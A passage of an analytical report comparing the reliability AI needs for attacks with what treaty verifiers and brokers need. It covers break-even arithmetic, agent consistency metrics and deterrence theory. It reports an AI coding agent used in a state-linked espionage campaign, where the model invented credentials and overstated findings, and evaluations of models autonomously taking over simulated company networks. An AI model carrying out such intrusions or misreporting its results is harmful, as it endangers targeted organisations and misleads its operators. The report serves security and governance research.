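# Reliability Thresholds for Harmful and Coordinating Uses of AI

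## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help people cause harm, and it can help rivals reach agreements and check that each side keeps them. The two uses differ in how often a system has to succeed to be worth using. A program that tries to break into computer networks might fail 95 times in 100. If each try takes little money or effort and failure carries no penalty, its owner can run it against a hundred networks and expect to get into about five. If the tries fail independently, twenty tries against a single network give a 64% chance of at least one success.

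Suppose an AI inspector judges whether governments are honouring a treaty and gets 5 verdicts in 100 wrong. At that error rate, a thousand checks of sites where everything is in order would produce about fifty false accusations. A government that means to cheat will look for the kind of case the inspector gets wrong and hide its violations there. The inspector may therefore be of no use to either government, even though its score is nineteen times that of the break-in tool, which is already useful to a burglar.

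The numbers are illustrative, and the contrast is familiar in computer security. Splunk's *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, a vendor's blog post, contrasts an attacker whose AI fails 95% of the time with a company's defenders, who cannot tolerate a 5% failure rate. Treaties add a difficulty because an inspector has to satisfy governments that distrust each other, any of which may be trying to fool the inspector. A company, by contrast, picks its own defensive software and can switch it off.

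### The argument and what it rests on

Stated generally, the argument runs:

1. Causing harm tolerates failure.
2. Reliance between rivals does not.
3. The same progress in AI therefore delivers usable harm before it delivers dependable coordination.

Part of the claim follows from logic and arithmetic. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), which is about how researchers judge one another's work, observes that attack claims need only be existential, while defensive claims are implicitly universal. An attack paper has to show only one case in which the attack works, but a defence has to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. This asymmetry applies to any technology, because one success establishes an existential claim and one failure refutes a universal one. Many cheap attempts can also make up for a low success rate, and the break-even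 point depends on what an attempt costs and what a success is worth.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that in computer security, attackers can usually rerun or adjust a failed attack with minimal consequences. Defenders suffer from both kinds of error, since wrongly flagging a program disrupts normal work and missing a single threat can compromise the whole defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) broadly agrees but adds conditions. A failed attempt can alert the defenders and expose the attacker's methods or infrastructure, which makes the next attempt harder. If an attacker needs to succeed before a crisis ends, a few defensive successes are enough. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network may have to get in many times. The "one success" that attackers need is a whole campaign, which has to get past every defence in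 its way.

The same work offers a thought experiment in which a strong defensive AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and a weak offensive AI finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand lies outside the million, the attacker gets in. But if the defender finds everything the attacker finds, the attacker fails however often it tries, because its failures are not independent. In that case, the 64% in the opening example would fall to zero.

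Rivals can tolerate some error, and how much is an empirical question too. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, records that diplomats have long accepted that no verification regime will be perfect. States have signed arms treaties on that understanding. The defensible version of the premise is that the error rate must be low enough for each party to rely on the result for its security, and that this is usually far lower than an attacker needs.

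The conclusion about timing also assumes that the harmful task and the coordinating task are roughly equally difficult. If they aren't, an AI can meet a high reliability threshold on the easier task before it meets a low one on the harder task. For example, if checking a log of computer use were simple and building a weapon were very hard, an AI could check logs correctly 99% of the time years before it could help build the weapon even 5% of the time.

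*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) provides some direct evidence against a built-in advantage for attackers. It put AI agents into contests in which teams attack each other's machines and lose points if their own services go down. When a defence counted only if it kept those services running, the difference between the rates of successful defence and successful first entry was not statistically significant. This does not prove that the rates are equal, and attackers in such a contest cannot move on to easier targets, but it does show that whether attackers have the advantage depends on the conditions.

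### Attack tools, verifiers and brokers

An *attack tool* is an AI system that causes harm, whether a person or group directs it or it acts on its own. For example, in November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. The blog post *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* notes that the model did 80 to 90% of the work in that campaign and occasionally invented login credentials. The attackers could discard the false credentials, but the same kind of error in a defender's list of incidents would have left people investigating break-ins that never happened.

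A *verifier* is a system or body that judges whether a party is keeping an agreement. It can consist of human inspectors, an AI or a mixture. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an AI version. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and specify the questions it must answer. The auditor reads all of one side's data, requests anything that seems to be missing, and sends both sides its conclusions and an assessment of whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operator then deletes the data. Forethought thinks the really useful versions may need very high reliability of certain types, and that the technical bar is substantially higher when the audited institution manipulates the data it hands over.

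In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, saw a meaningful opportunity for those who want a stronger convention. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) criticized the speech for spending less than two minutes on the subject and offering little substance. Trump did identify the hard part, which is building a system that everyone can trust, a much larger achievement than building one that a single country trusts.

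A *broker* is a go-between that helps parties reach or settle an agreement by negotiating, mediating or arbitrating. In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate, and a neutral system hears private information from both sides and searches for deals that both would accept. Only the neutral system is a broker, because each delegate negotiates for one side. Forethought says the security such a system would need in high-stakes negotiations is not possible today.

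For all three, the *reliability threshold* is the lowest success rate at which the system is worth using or relying on for the party concerned. This rate can differ between parties. A verifier can be reliable enough for a state with little to lose but not for its neighbour, and an agreement between them requires it to be reliable enough for both.

### Reliability, robustness and auditability

People often use "reliable AI" to mean any of several properties, and a system can have one without the others. *Reliability* is how often and how consistently a system does its task correctly under ordinary conditions. *Robustness to manipulation* is how well the system keeps performing when someone tries to make it fail. *Auditability* is how far outsiders, including rivals, can check for themselves how the system works and how well it works.

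Software that scores well at finding security flaws in code can still change its verdict after small edits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a test by Ullah and colleagues in which trivial renaming flipped GPT-4's verdict in roughly one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions flipped it in about one in four, though neither change makes code any safer. GPT-4 is an old model, so we can infer little about current models from the exact rates. But this kind of failure matters for a treaty because anyone who wants a different verdict can keep renaming things in the code until the software gives one.

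The same source reports that a model's score on a widely used test of flaw detection fell from 68% to about 3% when Ding and colleagues removed duplicated and mislabelled samples from the data. The score, called F1, combines the share of real flaws a system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. A verifier can therefore look reliable because the test is flawed, which is one reason rivals would want to run their own tests.

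Malware detectors can be accurate without being auditable. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* notes that AI-based detectors score very high on standard tests, but that users cannot tell why a detector flagged a given program or predict when it will be wrong. A company may accept this, but a government accused of breaking a treaty will ask for the reasons, and so will its allies.

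Conversely, cryptography can make a program auditable without making it accurate. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains how one country can run an agreed program on its own secret data and prove to another that the right program ran on the right data, without revealing the data. This is a strong form of auditability, but the proof would be just as valid if the agreed program missed a third of all violations.

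Robustness can also exist without reliability. A coin tossed by a neutral party in front of both delegations is very hard to manipulate, but it is worthless as a test for cheating. Real systems are less extreme, but their designers often give up some accuracy to gain robustness, or the reverse. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, expects persistent attackers to exploit whatever compromise defenders choose.

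An attack tool does not need most of these properties. Its user does not have to explain the tool's choices to anyone and can judge its quality by whether it gained access to its target. A verifier between rivals needs all three properties at once, so comparing success rates alone understates the difference between what the two uses require.

### What verification means between states

Verification between states means judging whether observed conduct fits agreed limits. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), an essay on nuclear lessons for AI, distinguishes this from the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material inside a country stays civilian. UNIDIR divides verification into monitoring what the parties do, analysing the information technically, and reaching a judgement on compliance. That judgement is often political, and the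 UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), the report of a panel of government experts, leaves ultimate responsibility for it with states. An AI could therefore do most of the monitoring and analysis while states still made the final judgement on compliance.

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a real violation that it fails to detect, and the *miss rate* is the share of real violations that it misses. A *false alarm* is a compliant case that it wrongly flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of compliant cases that it flags. "Wrong 5 times in 100" does not distinguish between them. The distinction matters because misses reward cheaters, while false alarms accuse honest parties and give them a reason to leave. A verifier can also have high overall accuracy and still be useless. If 1 site in 100 is in violation, an inspector that clears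 every site without looking is right 99% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%.

The speed of detection also matters. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for warning signs that are reliable enough to make violations very likely to come to light, and early enough to reveal them before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. The UN panel set a similar standard, that violations should be detected before they threaten the agreement's core security objectives. By that standard, a verifier may miss small breaches as long as it catches the dangerous ones in time.

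### Why the order of arrival matters

An agreement can prevent a catastrophe only if the parties can depend on it before the catastrophe becomes possible. The *coordination lag* is the time between when AI becomes good enough for catastrophic use and when it becomes good enough for rivals to rely on in an agreement. If the lag is two years, any agreement against the new danger has to rest on older ways of checking compliance, or on trust, during that time.

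*Time horizons* offer one way to estimate the lag. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that it completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. The same system has a shorter horizon at 99% than at 50%, and the time AI progress takes to raise the 99% horizon to today's 50% horizon gives a rough first estimate of the lag. The estimate is rough because consistency may improve more slowly than average ability, a difference that researchers at Princeton have tried to measure.

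A verifier also has to be ready before the danger arrives, because governments need time to negotiate the rules, test the system and come to believe the results. Forethought likewise argues that even once AI arbitrators are neutral, people will need a high level of confidence in them before accepting their decisions for meaningful stakes. Some of that work can start early. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that investing in verification now can lower the costs and security worries that would otherwise hinder later agreements. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for accelerating coordination tools because, when AI is improving fast, even a small speed-up could make a protective capability available before the dangerous one it counters.

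How much the lag matters depends on whether an agreement needs an AI verifier. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) holds that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) warns that trouble with verification could make AI treaties infeasible even if states agreed on the rules. But verification has worked without AI. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The UN panel also allowed that states may wish to proceed by other means where they cannot verify with confidence.

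Panda thinks the primary obstacles to nuclear verification have been political and expects the same for AI. Where that is so, a better AI inspector would not bring an agreement any sooner. The lag does harm where governments are willing to agree but older methods cannot detect violations. Limits on what a data center may compute are a likely example, because an X-ray of the machines would not reveal what they are working on. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for checking such limits, argues that the rules the United States and China could propose will depend largely on what they can verify, and that checks must withstand deliberate evasion wherever secret cheating could yield a strategic advantage.

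## Why the two uses need different success rates

An unreliable system is worth using when the expected gain from success exceeds the expected loss from failure. This rule applies both to an attacker and to a state that relies on a verifier, but their thresholds differ because they stand to gain and lose different amounts.

### The attacker's break-even point

Suppose an attempt costs *c* and pays *B* if it succeeds, which happens with probability *p*. The average return is *pB* − *c*, so the attempt is worth making when

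*p* > *c*/*B*

If an attempt costs $50 and a success brings in $100,000, the break-even success rate is 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 tries. A tool that fails 99.9% of the time would still bring in an average of $100 for every $50 spent. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the same condition from the defender's side. Attacks stop being profitable once the defence blocks more than 1 − *c*/*B* of them, where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *B* is the gain from a success. In this example, that threshold is 99.95%.

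In a simulation Anthropic ran in October 2025, AI agents searched 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, for unreported flaws. The agent running GPT-5 found two, worth $3,694 in all, at a cost of $3,476. Each contract cost about $1.22 to search and each success was worth $1,847 on average, so the agent needed to succeed on 0.066% of contracts to break even. It succeeded on 0.070%. With only two successes, the $218 profit could easily have been a loss. If the price of running the model halved, the required success rate would also halve, even if the model became no more skilled.

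The formula leaves out the cost of preparing an attack. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) multiplies the profit per victim by the number of victims, then subtracts the cost of finding a flaw and working out how to use it. This helps explain why attackers prefer popular software. Breaking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than breaking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. In the $50 example, a tool with a 0.1% success rate makes an average profit of $50 per attempt. If preparation cost $20,000, the attacker would need enough targets for 400 attempts to recover it.

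Attackers can also spend more on each attempt to raise their chance of success. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* points out that this raises *c*/*B* as well, so the extra effort may still be unprofitable. Attackers benefit when their success rate per dollar rises. AI can raise it even when its developers intended it for ordinary or defensive uses, because attackers can reuse the same abilities without paying to develop them.

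### One success in many tries, or no errors in many judgments

An attacker who makes *n* independent tries, each with probability *p* of success, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 2% success rate, 100 tries give the attacker an 87% chance of at least one success. A verifier that is right with probability *p* in each of *n* independent cases makes no errors with probability *p*^*n*. If it is right 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake.

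As the number of tries or cases grows, the success rate an attacker needs on each try falls, while the rate a verifier needs on each case rises. To have a 90% chance of at least one success in ten tries, an attacker needs a success rate of about 21%. To have a 90% chance of judging ten cases without error, a verifier must be right about 99% of the time. With 1,000 tries or cases, the attacker needs 0.23% and the verifier 99.99%.

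Researchers who test AI agents have a measure for each situation. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. It suits jobs such as writing code, where automatic tests can pick out the version that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in *r* of *N* runs of a task, the estimates are

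pass@k = 1 − C(*N* − *r*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*r*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs out of *a*. For example, an agent that succeeds in 10 of 20 runs has a pass@2 of 76% and a pass^2 of 24%. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

In τ-bench, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, the formula *p*^*n* would put its pass^8 at about 2%. The real figure was higher because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

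Newer models show the same pattern to very different degrees. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once in 20 tries | Tasks solved in all 20 tries |
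|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 (89%) | 38 (7%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate. Someone who needs one success in twenty tries would do better with Kimi-K3, while someone who needs every try to succeed would do much better with GPT-6 Astra. The usual way of reporting results hides this difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many studies for giving only the single-attempt success rate, too often from a single run.

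Occasional success can be a step towards reliable success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that a gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that a model can produce, but not consistently. Developers can then train the model to produce them more often. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-27B, using separate tasks, and raised its average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%.

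However, more capable models are not automatically more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. They found that agents able to solve a task often solved it on only some runs, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A model that always fails a task gets the same full consistency score as one that always solves it, so a high score alone would not qualify a model as a verifier.

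### What cheap retries depend on

The attacker's advantage depends on four assumptions: retries take few resources, the attacker can recognise a success, failures go unpunished, and attempts are independent.

Some attempts are expensive. If an attempt took $50,000 of laboratory work instead of $50 of computing, the break-even success rate for a $100,000 payoff would be 50%.

Many AI outputs look right when they are wrong, whereas a burglar can easily tell when he has got through a door. In the business tasks, about 81% of failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had changed a record, so a casual observer could have taken them for successes. If an attacker asks an AI for twenty plans but can carry out only one and cannot tell the good plans from the bad, the chance of success is the same as with a single plan.

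Punishment changes the threshold more than anything else in the formula. If every failure brings a penalty *F*, an attempt is worth making when

*p* > (*c* + *F*) / (*B* + *F*)

If an attempt costs $50 and success pays $100,000, a $100,000 penalty for failure raises the break-even success rate from 0.05% to 50%. A penalty of 99 times the payoff raises it to 99%, which is as demanding as many standards for a verifier. But if only one failure in a hundred leads to the $100,000 penalty, the attacker needs a success rate of only about 1%. Attackers therefore have low thresholds when they are hard to catch or have little to lose.

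Models of attack commonly assume that attempts are independent. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) explicitly treats each attempt as a separate trial with the same chance of success. On that assumption, the attacker learns nothing from a failure, so if the first attempt was worth making, the next one is too, however many have failed.

Test results for AI agents show that this can be badly wrong. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

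Suppose an attack tool's targets divide in the same way, and the tool has a 50% chance per try on the targets where its results vary. Its first try at a random target also has a 50% chance. After a failure, the target can't be an easy one and is more likely to be one the tool can never break, so the chance of success falls to 17% on the second try and 10% on the third. After ten failures it is just under 0.05%, so even an attacker with the $50 tool and the $100,000 payoff should give up. Ten tries succeed 67% of the time, compared with 99.9% if each try had an independent 50% chance, and further tries add almost nothing.

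The METR result comes from software tasks, most of them unrelated to hacking, with only six runs per task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* warns that a model that fails in every observed run may still have some chance of success. Six failures in a row are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%, and twenty with a rate as high as 14%. An attacker who needs a success rate of only 0.05% could reasonably keep trying on a task that a benchmark lists as never solved. The share of tasks with mixed results also varies between models. In the tests by Li and colleagues, it was 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 80% for Kimi-K3, so retrying would help a user of Kimi-K3 far more.

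Switching targets can help an attacker when retrying the same one no longer does. In the example above, the attacker has a 50% chance on each new target, whatever happened on the last one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that criminals who hold data to ransom can pick the hospital or school with the worst defences, while soldiers who need to unlock the doors of one particular building have no alternative target. Switching also fails when the targets have the same protection. If every hospital has installed the update that defeats the tool, the attacker will fail at all of them.

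### When relying on a verifier pays

A state deciding whether to rely on an agreement has to weigh its gain *G* from mutual compliance against its loss *L* if its partner cheats undetected. Let *s* be the probability that the partner cheats and *m* the verifier's miss rate. Detected cheating counts as zero, assuming the state finds out early enough to leave the agreement no worse off than if it had never joined.

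The partner complies with probability 1 − *s*, which gives an expected gain of (1 − *s*)*G*. The partner cheats and escapes detection with probability *s* × *m*, which gives an expected loss of *smL*. Reliance therefore pays when

(1 − *s*)*G* > *smL*

or, solving for the miss rate, when

*m* < (1 − *s*)*G* / (*sL*)

The highest miss rate a state can accept varies enormously with its suspicion and with what it stands to lose:

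| Chance that the partner cheats | Loss is 99 times the gain | Loss is 999 times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

At 100%, the state breaks even with no verifier, because it trusts its partner enough to take the risk. A verifier that misses 5% of violations would satisfy a state in the second row if its loss were 99 times its gain, but not if the loss were 999 times the gain. Engineers therefore cannot name a fixed accuracy at which a verifier is good enough for treaties without knowing which states will use it and what each fears from the other.

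The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the verifier's false alarm rate is *f* and the state loses the benefit of the agreement with each false alarm, the expected gain shrinks to (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)*G*. With a 10% chance of cheating, a 5% miss rate and a loss of 99 times the gain, the state could tolerate a false alarm rate of up to 45%. If each false alarm also set off a diplomatic crisis that did damage equal to five times the gain, the limit would fall to 7.5%. The tolerable rate thus depends largely on whether the parties can clear up false alarms without much damage.

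Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents in general need to be more reliable the more they act on their own. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes before they take effect, but unacceptable when it works alone. Under a treaty, inspectors who investigate an AI's warnings can prevent some of the harm from false alarms. They help less with misses, because a miss produces no warning to investigate.

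The miss rate in the formula, *m*, must be the rate for the violations a cheater would choose. Suppose a verifier catches 99% of the violations in a test set and misses the same 1% every time. If cheaters picked their methods at random, *m* would be 1%, but a cheater who discovers the blind spot will use it every time, which raises *m* to 100%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, a state that suspects a 10% chance of cheating should not rely on this verifier, even though its measured miss rate is far below the 9.1% limit. Consistent errors discourage an attacker from retrying the same target, but they let a cheater evade a verifier reliably.

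### Suspicion, stakes and the security dilemma

The quantities in the relying state's formula have counterparts in a classic theory of why states arm against each other. Political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) begins with the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can trap a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but if a hunter doubts that the others will stay, he will chase a rabbit instead, and voicing his doubt makes the others more likely to leave too.

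When the stag hunt is applied to states, catching the stag corresponds to mutual disarmament, and staying at the post while someone else leaves corresponds to being disarmed while others are armed. In the formula, *G* is what a state gains when all cooperate instead of all going their own way, *L* is what it loses by keeping its word while the other cheats, and *s* is how much it doubts that the other will cooperate. In Jervis's account, each state likewise estimates the probability that the other will cooperate and calculates the expected value of cooperating.

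Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the problem. A hunter who will starve without food today is likely to take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, whereas a well-fed hunter can wait. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about disturbances on the continent because the sea gave it time to respond. Austria had strong neighbours on its borders and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor showed its intentions. An inspector with a given miss rate might therefore have been reliable enough for Britain but not for Austria.

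Both suspicion and stakes are partly matters of opinion, since leaders act on how vulnerable they feel. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did. American officials similarly disagreed about whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would almost certainly be catastrophic. In the formula's terms, they disagreed about *L*, and more accurate information about Soviet progress would not have settled that disagreement.

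The *security dilemma* is that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A state that considers a verifier inadequate may build weapons as insurance. Its partner sees the weapons and becomes more suspicious. If the partner's estimate of the chance of cheating rises from 10% to 50%, the miss rate it can accept falls from about 9% to about 1%, assuming a loss 99 times the gain. The partner would then reject a verifier with a 5% miss rate, which it would have accepted before the weapons appeared.

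Jervis thinks inspection can ease the dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. Even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a partner will stay unaggressive, but it can relieve immediate worries and give warning. Splitting one large exchange into many small ones has a similar effect, because a state can stop after the first betrayal it detects. It then risks the loss from one small step, or from the few steps it takes to notice, for the gains from the whole series. Reducing *G* and *L* in the same proportion would not by itself change the acceptable miss rate.

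The stag hunt is a favourable case, because no hunter wants to cheat a cooperating group. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other game Jervis considers, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a state has reason to cheat even if it trusts its partner completely. A verifier can then help by making cheating less attractive, which lowers *s* as well as *m*. The formula treats *s* as fixed, so it understates the value of a verifier that deters cheating.

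## Attacks that pay off at low success rates

Attackers already use AI that makes frequent mistakes. They spread the work over many targets, try each one several times, check automatically which attempts worked and discard the rest. This is profitable when attempts cost so little that even a low success rate covers the total cost.

Hacking suits this approach because an attacker can often check an attempt by trying it on the target. A stolen password either opens an account or it doesn't. Someone who suspects a flaw in a program can write an *exploit*, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. If the exploit works, the flaw is real. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because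 of its hacking ability. Epoch AI thinks the model raises few false alarms partly because it is so good at writing exploits. Running a program cannot give a defender similar proof that it has no flaws.

In fraud, the attacker can tell from the victim's response whether an attempt worked. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* gives the example of Arup, an engineering firm that lost $25 million in early 2024 after criminals faked a video call with its finance chief. The fake only had to convince one audience long enough to get a transfer approved.

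### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means five, the group succeeded against about one target in six. This rate is only a rough estimate, because Anthropic interrupted the campaign and may not have confirmed every intrusion.

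People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while the model did 80 to 90% of the work, making several requests per second at its peak. In one example from the report, people spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing one to four hours of the model's work.

Besides inventing credentials, the model presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result it claimed, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The checking took time but did not stop the campaign. Public information presented as secret is harder to detect than a false credential, which fails at the first login. Someone has to know or find out that the information was public.

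The group's sustained, large-scale activity eventually led to its detection, and over the following ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified victims and authorities. By then the group had already broken into some high-value targets, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Losing some accounts is probably a minor setback for a state-backed group.

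### Simulated network attacks

The campaign shows that attackers can use an unreliable model, but not how often the model would succeed under controlled conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures this with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that an AI agent has to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

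In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Despite the seven failures, the institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had gained access to them. Airbus Protect (2026), a security company, pointed out that a 70% failure rate would be catastrophic in defence. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would have a 97% chance of at least one takeover.

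A 30% completion rate still requires considerable reliability within each run. If the 32 steps were independent and a single failure ended the run, the agent would have to succeed at each step about 96% of the time. Agents on the range can retry a step, so their success rate per try may have been lower.

Later models did much better:

| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
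| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for GPT-5.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) earlier reported the institute's first figure for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment.

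Zero Energy is the newest and hardest of the three ranges. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK agency that reviewed the range's design, responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

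Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the tests' main limits. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than intended. No security team was watching the network, so the tests cannot show whether the models would avoid detection. The institute nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes may be capable of more.

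These samples are small, so three successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and twelve in twelve with a rate as low as 74%. An attacker who can easily make many attempts could act on either result, but a government that needed a verifier to be right 99% of the time would learn little from twelve correct verdicts.

### Computing budgets and model generations

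Spending more on each attempt also makes success more likely, because some failures happen only when a model runs out of budget. The institute gave each run on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview kept making progress up to that limit, and the institute expects that it would have gone further with a larger budget. In a set of shorter hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and always solved all six without the limit.

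The price of a run varies far more between models than their success rates would suggest. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models even then. If DeepSeek V4-Pro's chance of finishing is effectively zero, running it 71 times would not help the attacker.

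Newer models move tasks out of that range. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, at both a 50% and an 80% success rate. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate for the 80% rate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. On The Last Ones, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 runs in 10, up from 3 for the earlier version. The period when the best AI completes only a minority of attacks can therefore be short.

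Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found the same pattern on real software. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that never completed Zero Energy, solved 19 of 197 challenges in the FrontierCyber test. Irregular still judged the model's abilities relevant to misuse because they included finding and exploiting serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems.

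On Irregular's test of longer attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, although its average success rate was only 27%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model averaged 59% on the same test. GPT-6 Astra also solved 63% of the easy FrontierCyber challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite, even with repeated attempts.

### Effects outside the tests

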